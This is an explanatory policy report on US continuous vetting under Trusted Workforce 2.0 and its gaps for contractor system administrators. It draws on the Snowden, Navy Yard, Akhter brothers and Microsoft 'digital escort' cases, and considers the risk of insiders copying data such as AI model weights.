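# Continuous vetting under Trusted Workforce 2.0 and its gaps for IT contractors

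## Clearances, reinvestigations and the people who run government computers

Personnel vetting is how the United States government decides whether to trust, and keep trusting, the people who work for it. It covers civil servants, members of the armed forces and employees of private contractors. For decades, the government rechecked these people through periodic reinvestigations, which repeated the background investigation every several years. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018 and should finish in September 2028, has replaced periodic reinvestigation with continuous vetting. Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records now run between investigations and alert a reviewer when they find something.

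The change matters a lot for system administrators because their jobs give them broad technical control over computers, accounts and stored data. An administrator who decides to leak can copy valuable data such as the weights of an advanced AI model, the numbers that make up the trained model and let whoever copies them run it. Continuous vetting would give warning only if leakers do something beforehand that its checks can detect. The old reinvestigation found nothing in at least one famous case.

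### Who needs a clearance

A security clearance is a decision that a person is eligible to see classified national security information. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains that, before getting access, the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" the information for their work. The three levels reflect how much a disclosure could harm national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Intelligence sources and methods, and some especially sensitive programmes, carry further restrictions.

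About 4.2 million people held clearances in October 2019. About 1.35 million of them were contractors or people who could not be identified as government employees. Half of this group held Top Secret clearances, compared with a quarter of government employees, so the group had almost as many Top Secret clearances as all government employees, including the military.

*Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) describes a public trust position as a job without access to classified information in which poor judgment or misconduct could still harm government operations or public confidence. The hiring agency judges the person's character and conduct, and a favourable decision gives no right to see classified information. Whether an administrator needs a clearance therefore depends largely on what is stored on the machines. Looking after unclassified model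 weights, for example, does not by itself require one.

People cannot apply for a clearance themselves. A contractor determines that an employee's job requires classified access and tells the agency it works for, which decides whether to sponsor the employee. The employee then fills in a long questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts about 95 percent of federal background investigations, usually investigates. In the final step, adjudication, a federal employee weighs the evidence under 13 published guidelines, which include allegiance, foreign influence, finances and the use of information technology. Other agencies must generally accept the result, so an administrator can carry a clearance from one contract to the next.

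Edward Snowden's career shows how quickly that can happen. According to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), a University of Maryland research centre sponsored him for a Top Secret clearance in 2005, and he used it to work at the centre's reception desk. Four months later a contractor hired him as a system administrator on a CIA contract, and in 2006 he joined the CIA itself. In March 2009 another contractor put him forward for an administrator's job at the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA checked the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database, saw nothing adverse and approved him within two weeks of the contractor's request. An entry was then added to his record, but the NSA did not learn of it at the time because it had already done its check. In 2010 the CIA refused him access to its information, apparently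 because of the same entry.

### What an administrator can reach

Need to know works reasonably well for ordinary users, who see the files their jobs require. It is much harder to apply to administrators, who run the servers, accounts and storage for everyone else. Snowden's job at the NSA's site in Hawaii routinely involved moving large numbers of files between internal servers. His administrator privileges also let him search colleagues' personal network drives, which his job did not require. Administrators can also disrupt systems. In June 2012 a software patch that Snowden installed crashed a group of classified servers and cut several NSA sites off from the network.

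According to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, Snowden removed more than 1.5 million classified documents using methods that required no advanced computer skills. He is accused of crimes over the leak and had not returned from Russia to face the charges when the committee reported.

### What the old reinvestigation contained

By 2013 the rules called for a reinvestigation every 5 years at Top Secret, every 10 at Secret and every 15 at Confidential, according to the Department of Defense's *Internal Review of the Washington Navy Yard Shooting* (2013). *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* (Jones, 2026) cites a 2017 job aid that gave 6 years for Top Secret, an extension the Director of National Intelligence had endorsed because of a backlog.

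The content of investigations differed by level as much as the timing did. For a contractor at Secret, the standard investigation consisted of a credit check and checks with national agencies and local ones, such as police departments. The Department of Defense priced it at $210. Only a fifth to a quarter of Secret investigations needed an interview with the subject to resolve an issue, which added $550. A Top Secret investigation cost $3,959, and much of its value came from interviews. Continuous vetting therefore took little away from most Secret holders, whose old investigations were already mainly record checks done once every ten years, but it removed a scheduled interview for Top Secret holders.

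What that conversation should have included is easiest to see from a case where it failed. Snowden came up for reinvestigation in the autumn of 2010, and a contractor for the Office of Personnel Management finished the work in May 2011 without finding anything derogatory. After the leak, the National Counterintelligence Executive went back over the file and judged it incomplete. As the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence relates, the investigators:

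- never tried to verify his employment at the CIA or to speak to his supervisors there;
- did not independently check his own account of a past security violation;
- found no character references beyond the two people he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend.

Automated record checks can return an arrest or an unpaid debt, but they provide no way to question a person about an odd answer or to find an acquaintance the person preferred not to name. They also miss a former manager's opinion unless the manager entered it into a system that the checks consult. One of Snowden's CIA supervisors had documented six counselling sessions about his behaviour at work in the seven months to April 2008. A credit check would not have revealed them, but a telephone call to that supervisor might well have.

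Continuous vetting does, however, also take in information from the person's own agency, and investigators can still hold interviews to follow up on an alert. The old investigations were also often poor. The Department of Defense reported that reviewers assessed 31 percent of investigations by the Office of Personnel Management, then its supplier, as inadequate or incomplete. Continuous vetting should be compared with the reinvestigations that people actually received, including Snowden's.

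### The two cases of 2013

Snowden's disclosures began in June 2013. On September 16 of that year, Aaron Alexis shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard before police killed him. Alexis held a Secret clearance and worked for The Experts, an information technology firm and Navy subcontractor. Both cases were used to argue for checking people between investigations, though one supports that argument much better than the other.

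It fits Alexis, whose background was investigated in 2007 and not due for another check until 2017. The House Oversight Committee's *Slipping Through the Cracks* (2014) notes that a string of violent incidents after 2007 would have come to light only at that renewal. Cleared people and their supervisors had a duty to report derogatory information in the meantime, but it was not effectively enforced. The long interval was only part of the problem, even in his case. The 2007 investigators had not learned that an earlier arrest in Seattle involved a firearm. His Navy command did not enter several adverse incidents in the security records, and his employer did not report behaviour that pointed to psychological instability. The Department of Defense conceded that even a clearance process without these gaps would not have been designed to stop such violence, but it still recommended continuous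 evaluation, the earlier and narrower term for automated record checks, for its entire cleared population. The White House's *Progress on Security and Suitability* describes a further 120-day review of vetting across the government, which the president ordered after the shooting.

Snowden's background review was up to date when he began his mass downloads in July 2012, fourteen months after his reinvestigation closed and years before the next one was due. The House intelligence committee argued, in a passage that the Federation of American Scientists reproduced, that continuous evaluation of employees and contractors might have prevented the leak. It cited signals such as foreign travel, reports of foreign contacts and financial disclosures. But much of the evidence in the committee's own 2016 review is of a different kind, such as quarrels with managers, inflated résumés and a sharp rebuke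 about three weeks before the downloads began. More frequent record checks would have brought the next review forward but might not have revealed any of this to the reviewer.

### How the law changed

The periodic reinvestigation is based on Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in August 1995. It made cleared employees subject to reinvestigation and left the frequency to separate standards. An order from the White House (2008) defined continuous evaluation as a review of a cleared person's background that could include new checks of commercial and government databases. *Executive Order 13764* (2017), dated January 17, made continuous evaluation a requirement. Jones explains that it added a section to the 1995 order subjecting everyone eligible for classified access to continuous evaluation, on terms set by the Director of National Intelligence.

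Trusted Workforce 2.0 followed, initially aiming to speed up vetting. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) describes a backlog of about 725,000 open cases in 2018, when the reform began. The first phase cut the backlog to under 200,000 and moved most investigations from the Office of Personnel Management to the Defense Department. On February 6, 2020, the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Personnel Management jointly ruled that a person in a national security position who is enrolled in a conforming continuous vetting programme counts as complying with the reinvestigation duty. This made separate reinvestigations unnecessary for enrolled people without repealing the 1995 requirement. Agencies began enrolling people in the same fiscal year.

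In May 2026, DCSA announced the end of the requirement for cleared industry, meaning the companies and staff that do classified work under the National Industrial Security Program. Staff must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years. At the end of June, DCSA stopped taking orders for reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, though it is still working through earlier orders. Orders had already fallen from 7,716 in the first three months of 2025 to 73 in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

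Four bodies share the responsibility:

- The Performance Accountability Council, whose chair is a senior official at the Office of Management and Budget, leads the reform and answers to the president for it.
- The Director of National Intelligence sets vetting policy for people in national security positions.
- The Office of Personnel Management sets it for everyone else, public trust positions included.
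- The Defense Department, which now goes by the name Department of War, oversees DCSA, which runs the main continuous vetting service as well as most investigations.

The official case for the change is strong. The Defense Department told the Performance Accountability Council that potentially adverse information now arrives on average three years sooner for Top Secret holders and seven years sooner for Secret holders. An event at a random point in a five-year review cycle would wait an average of two and a half years for the next review, and one in a ten-year cycle would wait five, so the reported gains are larger than expected. Late reinvestigations may explain part of the difference. The averages cover only adverse information that continuous vetting collects, so they leave out anything an interview would have revealed but no record contains.

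### Money, foreign ties, and ideology or grievance

Whether records contain the right information depends on why people betray a trust. The warning signs are roughly of three kinds: money trouble or unexplained wealth; ties to a foreign country; and ideology or grievance, meaning a cause that a person puts before the job or a grudge against an employer. The best public figures on motive come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Defense Department research group. Its report *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) compares 209 people by the period when they began spying. The table gives the share for whom each motive was the only or main one.

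| Main motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |

The remaining cases involved wanting to please someone, coercion, thrills or recognition. Since 1990, money and divided loyalties have been almost equally common as main motives, so monitoring only bank accounts and credit files would address the main motive of little more than a third of recent offenders. Only 7 of the 67 recent offenders acted for money alone, 45 had several motives, and 68 percent received no payment.

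The categories do not match the warning signs neatly. Herbig defines divided loyalties as a commitment to another country or cause above the United States, so a person with family abroad and a person with a political conviction fall into the same category, though they would leave very different traces. That category has also grown since 1990 partly because the definition of espionage widened to include leaks, export violations and economic espionage. The coders worked from published accounts, and for some offenders the only evidence of motive was what they said after their arrest.

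The more serious limit is that the study includes only people whose spying came to light. Herbig takes it as certain that others remain undiscovered. The table overstates money as a motive if payments make spies easier to find, and overstates divided loyalties if foreign contacts draw more attention from counterintelligence officers. The data are not enough to determine which is true. They would also omit the offender of most interest here, an administrator who copied something and gave no one a reason to look.

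## Which contractors are enrolled and which are not

An administrator may also go unnoticed simply because continuous vetting does not cover them. Coverage depends on how an agency has categorized the person's job, and if the person works for an outside hosting company, an agency may never have categorized it. Four people who do much the same work could therefore receive very different scrutiny. The table shows the situation in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June).

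| Administrator's position | Who checks them at the start | Continuous vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared for classified information | Federal government | Yes, as a group |
| Public trust | Federal government | 54% of the group enrolled |
| Low-risk | Federal government | Not yet; due from September 2027 |
| Hosting company employee outside federal vetting | Employer | None |

Agencies decide which of the first three rows applies by designating each position's risk and sensitivity. Knouff (2026) warned agencies in *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan*, an Office of Personnel Management memorandum, that designating a position too low exposes them to additional risk because the vetting will not match the duties. Designating it too high wastes money. Administrators' jobs seem especially easy to designate too low. If nothing on the servers is classified, the work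 can pass for routine technical support, even though the administrator controls everything stored there.

### Enrolment by group

The Performance Accountability Council put enrolment across the whole vetted workforce at 78 percent in that quarter, up from 72 percent three quarters earlier. The council started with people in national security positions, including everyone with a clearance, and they are now enrolled. Most of the remaining 22 percent must therefore be public trust and low-risk staff. The council expects the overall rate to rise when low-risk enrolment begins, which implies that the total already includes low-risk staff.

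Public trust enrolment is well behind schedule. Agencies had to enrol the entire group by September 30, 2025, but had reached only 27 percent in the quarter ending that day. The rate later rose to 34, 35 and then 54 percent. The council rated its progress on managing risk as "poor", the second-lowest of its five grades, and blamed delays in improving continuous vetting.

More of the gap should close soon, since the Department of Homeland Security has agreed to speed up its enrolment. But part of any further rise in the percentage enrolled may come from a smaller staff total rather than new enrolments. The council has asked agencies to recount their public trust staff after the recent cuts to the federal workforce, and it expects the new totals to be lower.

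The Performance Accountability Council expects to have most of the group enrolled by the end of 2026. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the date for full enrolment at one of the two more advanced stages of continuous vetting, which draw on more sources of data. Low-risk staff are due to start enrolling in September 2027, and the whole workforce should be enrolled by September 2028.

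These delays matter more now that agencies can seldom order a reinvestigation instead. A public trust administrator whose agency is late may have neither continuous vetting nor a scheduled reinvestigation. It is unclear how many contractors this affects, because the council's percentages combine them with civil servants. The public trust group includes many contractors, and their number can change a lot from quarter to quarter.

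Cleared industry has a separate count, which Tom Giancoli, a DCSA branch chief, gave on September 2, 2026, at a meeting of the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC), where officials and contractors discuss security rules. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported the figure as about 948,000 industry employees, while ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, reported roughly 984,000. One of them probably swapped two digits. Both described the number as about a quarter of everyone enrolled, which is too rough to show which figure is correct, but the difference of 36,000 matters little. At the same meeting, the Department of Energy reported nearly 121,000 cleared employees enrolled in its own systems and DCSA's service.

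Neither industry figure measures how many people now work on classified contracts. ClearanceJobs notes that information keeps arriving about people who have changed employers or left trusted positions, and that DCSA has had trouble reaching some of them about alerts.

Not every check applies to every enrolled contractor. DCSA is adding contractors in phases to Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints the bureau holds. According to NISPPAC's March meeting minutes (2026), people with suitable fingerprints on file since May 2018 come first, then those with prints on file since June 2010, then everyone else. The first two phases are free for companies. At the time of the meeting, DCSA was still looking for ways to reduce or remove the cost of the third, which would cover some of the longest-serving staff if their prints are old or missing.

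### How a contractor joins and leaves

A cleared contractor's enrolment depends on a record in the Defense Information System for Security, DCSA's database of clearances. The company takes ownership of the employee's record, normally through its facility security officer, who handles the company's security duties. DCSA can then see which company is responsible for that person.

DCSA also needs a recent questionnaire, with signed releases that permit the checks. Companies use reports from the database to find staff who are approaching the five-year limit and then submit new forms. DCSA's *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance*, which the May 2026 rules replaced, already required a form every five years and addressed the complaint that this was more often than before. According to Executive Gov, DCSA argues that fresh forms give the automated checks more accurate information and save time in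 tracing people.

DCSA's database does not show everyone's enrolment. Some contractors work for intelligence agencies that run their own continuous vetting, and those agencies and DCSA still recognise each other's enrolments only to a limited extent. An administrator with a long record of intelligence work could be under continuous checks that a new employer's security officer cannot see. If a company cannot confirm an employee's enrolment in the database, it may have to submit a new questionnaire to be safe.

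The same record also governs departures. DCSA's *Agency News* announced a new "unenrolled" status from April 2, 2026, for people who lose their affiliation with a security office. They have a 45-day grace period. If another cleared company takes ownership in that time, the checks should continue without a break, which would help with administrators who move between contractors, as Snowden did.

Someone who stays out for longer drops out of continuous vetting. That is reasonable for most people, since they have also lost their access. But if a former administrator copied something before leaving, their finances might suddenly improve months after the checks stopped.

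The system also depends on accurate enrolment records. On January 22, 2026, DCSA installed a software update that caused the database to wrongly show some people as unenrolled, and on January 30 it announced that it had corrected the entries. DCSA described a fault in the records, which does not establish that any checks stopped. But companies use those records to see whether their staff are covered, so some may have had wrong information for about a week.

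### The Akhter brothers

The last row of the table covers people checked only by their employer. Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia, appear to have been in or close to this group when they worked for Opexus. The Washington company supplies software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosts data for some of them.

Both had already committed crimes as government contractors. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a republished Bloomberg investigation, reports that in 2014 Muneeb was working for the Department of Homeland Security when he broke into a cosmetics company's website and stole thousands of customers' card numbers. Sohaib did technical support for the State Department's consular bureau and took passport and visa information from its systems, including that of a federal agent investigating him. The brothers also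 planned to install a device to give them remote access to the State Department's network. Prosecutors said the brothers wanted to create and sell false passports and visas.

They pleaded guilty in June 2015. That October a judge sentenced Muneeb to three years and three months in prison and Sohaib to two years.

Opexus hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024, after background checks that went back seven years. Their guilty pleas were more than eight years old by then. CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins* points out that a search for either name would have turned up press coverage of the case. Opexus told CyberScoop that its checks were consistent with government and industry standards, but conceded that it should have done more.

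The seven-year limit only partly explains the failure. Muneeb's sentence, counted from October 2015, could have kept him in prison well into 2018, which was within the period Opexus was supposed to examine, so a careful look at his employment history should have found a gap. Opexus has since lengthened its standard check to ten years. That would have covered the 2015 convictions when it hired each brother, but by a margin of less than two years.

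The federal vetting that the jobs required is harder to establish. Sohaib told Bloomberg that Opexus hired him on the understanding that certain clearances would come through. He said they never did, so the company kept moving him between tasks. He later described himself to government customers as one of the company's "uncleared personnel". The brothers' jobs involved case management systems for the Internal Revenue Service, the Defense Department and other agencies.

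Some evidence, however, suggests that the government may have vetted Muneeb for the Opexus job. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) mentions a federal agency's identity card, which he took to Texas after he was fired, and a Department of Homeland Security laptop that he allegedly tried to use. Agencies normally issue such cards only after some kind of background check. But the indictment does not identify the agency or the date of issue, so the card is weak evidence that the government vetted him for that job.

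The clearest government requirement applied to the company, Opexus, which held a certification from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), the program that approves cloud services for federal use. The Senate HELP Committee (2026), whose chairman, Bill Cassidy, wrote to Opexus that February, noted that certified contractors must have policies for screening their staff. Opexus had such a policy and carried out checks, but still hired two people who had gone to prison for crimes that included hacking the State Department.

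In early 2025, Opexus wanted Sohaib to work with the inspector general's office of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The job would have given him wide access to sensitive financial data, so the FDIC required a background check. Its inspector general had earlier described such checks as a routine requirement for contractors as well as employees (FDIC OIG, 2023). Officials found the convictions during the check and warned Opexus that the brothers were an insider threat.

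Opexus fired both in an online meeting on February 18, 2025. The company had disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m., but Muneeb's still worked. According to the indictment, he began deleting government databases at 4:56 and had deleted about 96 by 5:52. The deleted data included a Homeland Security database, files from sensitive investigations and many records of public requests for information. Later that evening he copied about 1,805 Equal Employment Opportunity Commission files to a USB drive. Opexus found that some of the deleted data could not be recovered.

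The misconduct began before the dismissal. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* describes evidence from Sohaib's trial that on February 1, more than two weeks earlier, he looked up the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the commission. He gave the password to Muneeb, and someone then used it to enter that person's email account.

Both brothers now have new convictions. Muneeb pleaded guilty on April 15, 2026, to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. On May 7 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and possessing a firearm as a felon. The Justice Department said then that he would be sentenced on September 9. Its case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, last updated on July 10, lists one sentencing hearing, on December 16, 2026, without specifying which brother it is for.

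The case is a weak argument for continuous vetting. The brothers' convictions were already eight years old when Opexus hired them, so checks for new events would have added little. An ordinary federal investigation at the start would probably have kept them out, as the FDIC's check did once somebody ordered it. A check of outside records also would not have shown that Sohaib had looked up a password at work on February 1.

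The case is better evidence of how little protection there is when a position falls outside federal vetting. Cassidy asked Opexus whether it screens employees again after hiring them, as continuous vetting does for cleared staff. A ten-year check at hiring is done only once. If an AI developer or an agency kept unclassified model weights with a hosting company on similar terms, the security of those weights would depend on the company's hiring process and on how quickly it could cut off an administrator it had decided to dismiss.

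### Cleared escorts, uncleared engineers

Even where the rules require a vetted person to operate a system, someone else may be making the technical decisions. In July 2025, Renee Dudley of ProPublica reported in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems, which held sensitive but unclassified data. The engineers had no clearances and could not work on the systems directly, so Microsoft paired them with "digital escorts", people in the United States who held clearances.

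An engineer explained the task and supplied the commands, and the escort entered them. ProPublica found that many escorts knew far less about the technology than the engineers they supervised. One escort told ProPublica that escorts had to trust that the engineers' work was not malicious because they could not really tell.

The arrangement met a rule about who could access the system, but the person with the clearance was not the one with the expertise. Continuous vetting could alert a reviewer to an escort's debts or arrest, but it had no access to equivalent records about an engineer in China. An escort with a clean record could still enter a harmful command without recognising it. The reporting did not establish that any engineer had used the arrangement to sabotage a system or steal data.

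Microsoft initially defended the practice, telling ProPublica that its staff and contractors followed government requirements, that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that the escorts received training. Within days of the report, it said that engineering teams in China would no longer provide technical help for the Defense Department's cloud services.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a two-week review of the department's cloud contracts. In August he announced that the use of Chinese nationals on its cloud systems had ended. He also said the department had sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and that an outside auditor would examine the escort programme. The department opened its own investigation into whether the engineers had put anything harmful into the code.

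## How the automated record checks work

Continuous vetting consists mostly of comparing an enrolled administrator's personal details with records that other organisations keep. If police arrest a contractor's cleared system administrator for drunk driving, a reviewer might learn of it within days, weeks later or never. This depends on whether the arrest reaches a database that the system checks, whether the software matches it to the right person, and whether it is classed as serious enough for an alert.

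### From identity details to an alert

The process starts with the questionnaire that the administrator's company submits every five years. Under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), an agency office loads each contractor's questionnaire into the records system that supports continuous vetting.

The fullest public description of the next steps comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which runs its own checking system for agencies that subscribe. It is separate from DCSA's service but uses similar kinds of records. According to ODNI's *Continuous Evaluation Records* (2024), a privacy notice, the details that go in are:

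- current and former names, gender, and date and place of birth;
- Social Security number and passport information;
- current and past addresses, personal email addresses and phone numbers;
- the type of employment, such as contractor or government.

The Department of Defense keeps much more in its own vetting files, including employment history and the names of relatives and associates. Those details help an investigator, but an automated search mainly needs enough information to identify one person.

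Information reaches the system in two ways. When DCSA announced in October 2021 that it had enrolled all Defense Department clearance holders, Federal Times explained that other agencies would notify DCSA of events such as a criminal investigation or a foreclosure, and that DCSA's own software would also scan databases. A notice can arrive as soon as the other agency has something to report, but a scan finds new information only when it runs. DCSA's public explanation, *Continuous Vetting*, says only that checks can draw data at any time while a person remains eligible. ODNI's notice gives no schedule either, so "continuous" need not mean that every database is searched every day.

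The software must also distinguish the administrator's records from those of other people with the same name. A court record may give a name and birth date but no Social Security number. Route Fifty's *DOD launches 'continuous vetting'* (2021) reported that DCSA still needed human analysts to sort out false hits. ODNI has exempted records in its system from some of the usual rights to see and correct personal data, so an enrolled person may have trouble finding and fixing a wrong match.

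Not every correct match matters, so ODNI applies what a Federal Register notice calls "business rules" to the results. A rule might set how large an unpaid debt must be to count. Strict rules spare reviewers many trivial results but also discard weak signs that might have mattered in combination. Without knowing the thresholds, outsiders cannot tell how much the system discards before anyone looks at it.

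Whatever passes the rules becomes an alert. DCSA then assesses whether it is valid and worth investigating.

### The seven categories of data

DCSA lists seven categories of alert: terrorism, foreign travel, financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and eligibility. It gives little more than their names, so the details in the table are partly inferred from the databases ODNI describes and from how such records are normally created.

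| Category | What it can show | How soon | What it cannot contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | A match with a government terrorism database | After an agency has listed the person | Beliefs or plans that no agency knows about |
| Criminal activity | An arrest, charge or conviction | Almost at once through the FBI's fingerprint service; otherwise after the record reaches a searched database | Crimes that nobody has discovered or reported |
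| Financial activity | A transaction reported as suspicious | After a financial institution notices and reports it | Transactions that raised no suspicion |
| Credit | Missed payments, heavy borrowing, debts in collection | After the lender updates the credit bureau, often monthly | The reason for the debt, or most income and savings |
| Foreign travel | A trip that appears in government travel records | After the travel record reaches the system | What the person did abroad and whom they met |
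| Public records | Lawsuits, bankruptcies, tax debts | After a court or office files the record and a data supplier collects it | Private disputes and dealings that were never filed |
| Eligibility | A change in clearance status | After the responsible agency enters it | Concerns that the agency did not enter |

Most of the delay in detecting a problem may come before there is a record to find. An administrator can be in financial difficulty for months before missing a payment, and a lawsuit may be filed a year after the dispute that led to it. Faster searches shorten only the time between a record's creation and its discovery. DCSA has looked for ways to reduce that time. A FedOps summary of one DCSA request for information about possible suppliers describes a public records service that would report derogatory information within 24 hours, but the request does not show that DCSA has such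 a service.

Two of the categories concern money but come from different sources. Credit data covers borrowing and repayment, while the financial activity category depends on someone having found a transaction suspicious. A person with no debts and an unexplained payment would look fine in the credit data and might not appear in the financial activity data. Travel data can show that an administrator went abroad, and a reviewer can compare the trip with what the person reported, but it cannot show a foreign relationship conducted from home.

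Eligibility is the category that best fits a known failure in Snowden's case, in which the NSA checked his record once and missed an entry added later. Repeated checks of clearance status are designed to catch this kind of change. They would have helped only if the system had access to the entry, a rule treated it as significant, and someone at the NSA acted on it.

Some useful information falls outside these databases. Nextgov's *DOD Now Continuously Monitoring Clearance Holders’ Credit and Criminal Records* (2021) mentioned other agencies' internal investigations as a further source. ODNI's notice also includes "personnel vetting surveys", which could collect information that no existing record contains, but it does not explain who answers them or what questions they include. DCSA told Route Fifty in 2021 that it might later add social media activity.

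None of the seven categories covers what administrators do on the computers they run. Someone who copied model weights at work would create no new entry in a credit file or court register. A separate system, user activity monitoring, is meant to record that activity.

### Stages 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0

Not everyone enrolled gets all of these checks. The government is introducing continuous vetting in three stages, numbered 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0, and an administrator's stage affects which warning signs can produce an alert.

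DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* (2022), a one-page guide for agencies, shows the basic difference between stages 1.25 and 1.5. Stage 1.25, the service at that time, checked criminal and terrorism records, and stage 1.5 was to add suspicious financial activity and foreign travel. The guide does not list every check. It omits credit reports from both stages, though Route Fifty had listed them in 2021 as part of the vetting of Defense Department clearance holders, so the exact boundary is uncertain. Stage 1.25 clearly covers less, however, and an administrator vetted at that stage could take several unexplained trips abroad without the automated checks detecting them.

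According to the Performance Accountability Council, the whole national security population, including cleared contractors, is at stage 1.5. Most enrolled public trust staff have also moved up from 1.25 to 1.5, and the council aims to complete the move by December 2026. Low-risk staff are not yet at any stage.

People enrolled at a stage have not always been receiving its checks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that more than 53,700 public trust staff were enrolled in March 2025. But a note in GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) reports that DCSA's director confirmed the agency was not continuously vetting everyone enrolled. GAO did not say how many people this affected or whether any were contractors. Enrolment rates for public trust staff since then may also include people who are not being continuously vetted.

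Stage 2.0 is harder to describe because the council's progress figures do not list the data it will add. The council counts investigative steps triggered by an event or the passage of time as part of continuous vetting, along with automated checks and agency information. Those investigative steps are still incomplete. Agencies have been using the old reinvestigation to resolve serious issues raised by alerts, and the council expects this to continue until new investigative products are ready. Stage 2.0 should therefore change what investigators do as well as what the software searches.

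The council expects the national security population to reach 2.0 in fiscal 2028 (October 2027 to September 2028). The move cannot happen sooner because 2.0 needs new functions in the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), an IT system that the Defense Department has been building since 2016 and plans to finish at the end of fiscal 2027.

### Rap Back and new arrests

The criminal checks have already improved without that system. Rap Back, short for Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back, keeps a person's fingerprints on file and compares them with others the FBI receives. If the police fingerprint the administrator after the drunk-driving arrest and send the prints to the FBI, Rap Back can match them to the stored set and notify DCSA. DCSA (2026) says the notice arrives in real time.

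DCSA previously had less certain ways to find out about a contractor's arrest. Its automated checks used personal details to search law enforcement and public records for arrests and citations. Another agency might also share what it knew, and the administrator had a duty to report the arrest. A search by personal details can miss a record with a misspelled name or return someone else's. Fingerprints largely prevent these errors, and DCSA no longer depends on the administrator's report to learn of the arrest quickly.

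The other checks are still needed alongside Rap Back because police may issue a citation without taking fingerprints, and local records may contain cases that never reach the FBI. A Rap Back notice reports a change in a criminal record but may include little detail about what happened. In the Alexis case, investigators knew of the Seattle arrest but not that it involved a firearm. Even with an instant notice of such an arrest, someone would still have to obtain and read the police report.

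GAO surveyed 45 agencies that use the service, and the main benefit they reported from Trusted Workforce 2.0 was timely information about their staff, chiefly through continuous vetting and Rap Back. The survey recorded officials' opinions, not how many arrests Rap Back found that the older checks would have missed.

On January 15, 2021, the Director of National Intelligence and the acting head of the Office of Personnel Management set out the move from reinvestigations to continuous vetting. DCSA first ran a pilot with a few companies, then announced on February 25, 2026, that it would extend continuous vetting to more contractors. Enrolment was to begin on April 1.

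By that date companies had to give every cleared employee a set of FBI notices and keep proof that they had. Employees did not have to sign anything. DCSA and the FBI enrol people whose fingerprints they already hold, so the only change most administrators would notice is the paperwork.

Contractors whose fingerprints are older or missing must wait for a later phase. The second of the three phases starts only when the first is complete, and DCSA has set no date for the third. Until then, these contractors remain subject to the older checks. If two administrators in the same office with the same clearance were arrested on the same night, DCSA could learn of one arrest weeks after the other.

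### The delayed computer system

The National Background Investigation Services (NBIS) system is supposed to connect the databases and software used for these vetting checks. It began as a response to two breaches at the Office of Personnel Management in 2015, which exposed vetting files on more than 22 million federal employees and contractors. The government assigned the Defense Department to replace the office's old systems, and the department planned to have NBIS fully working in 2019.

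It missed that date and several later ones. According to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO's February testimony to a House subcommittee, DCSA took over the project in October 2020 and expected to deliver all the initial functions by the end of fiscal 2023 and shut down the old systems a year later. It paused development in early 2024 after more missed milestones. The department then decided to modernise the code of the existing systems and move their data to the cloud instead of building an entirely new infrastructure.

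By the end of fiscal 2024, the department had spent about $1.1 billion on developing NBIS and $1.3 billion on maintaining the old systems, for a total of $2.4 billion. It projects spending another $2.2 billion from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2031. It now aims to finish development by the end of fiscal 2027 and shut down the old infrastructure in fiscal 2028.

GAO judged the new cost estimate reliable, partly because a separate Defense Department office had produced its own figure for comparison. It had less confidence in the new schedule, which failed two of GAO's four tests. DCSA had not identified the critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay pushes back the finish date, and had not analysed the risks to the schedule as a whole.

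NBIS officials disputed the criticism. They told GAO that they develop the software in small increments and regularly discuss how short-term work affects cost and timing. They argued that a fixed critical path would misrepresent and constrain the work. This is a reasonable defence of how programmers plan short-term work, but agencies need to know when the functions they depend on will arrive. GAO also pointed out that DCSA had promised in its April 2025 action plan to produce a schedule that met all four tests.

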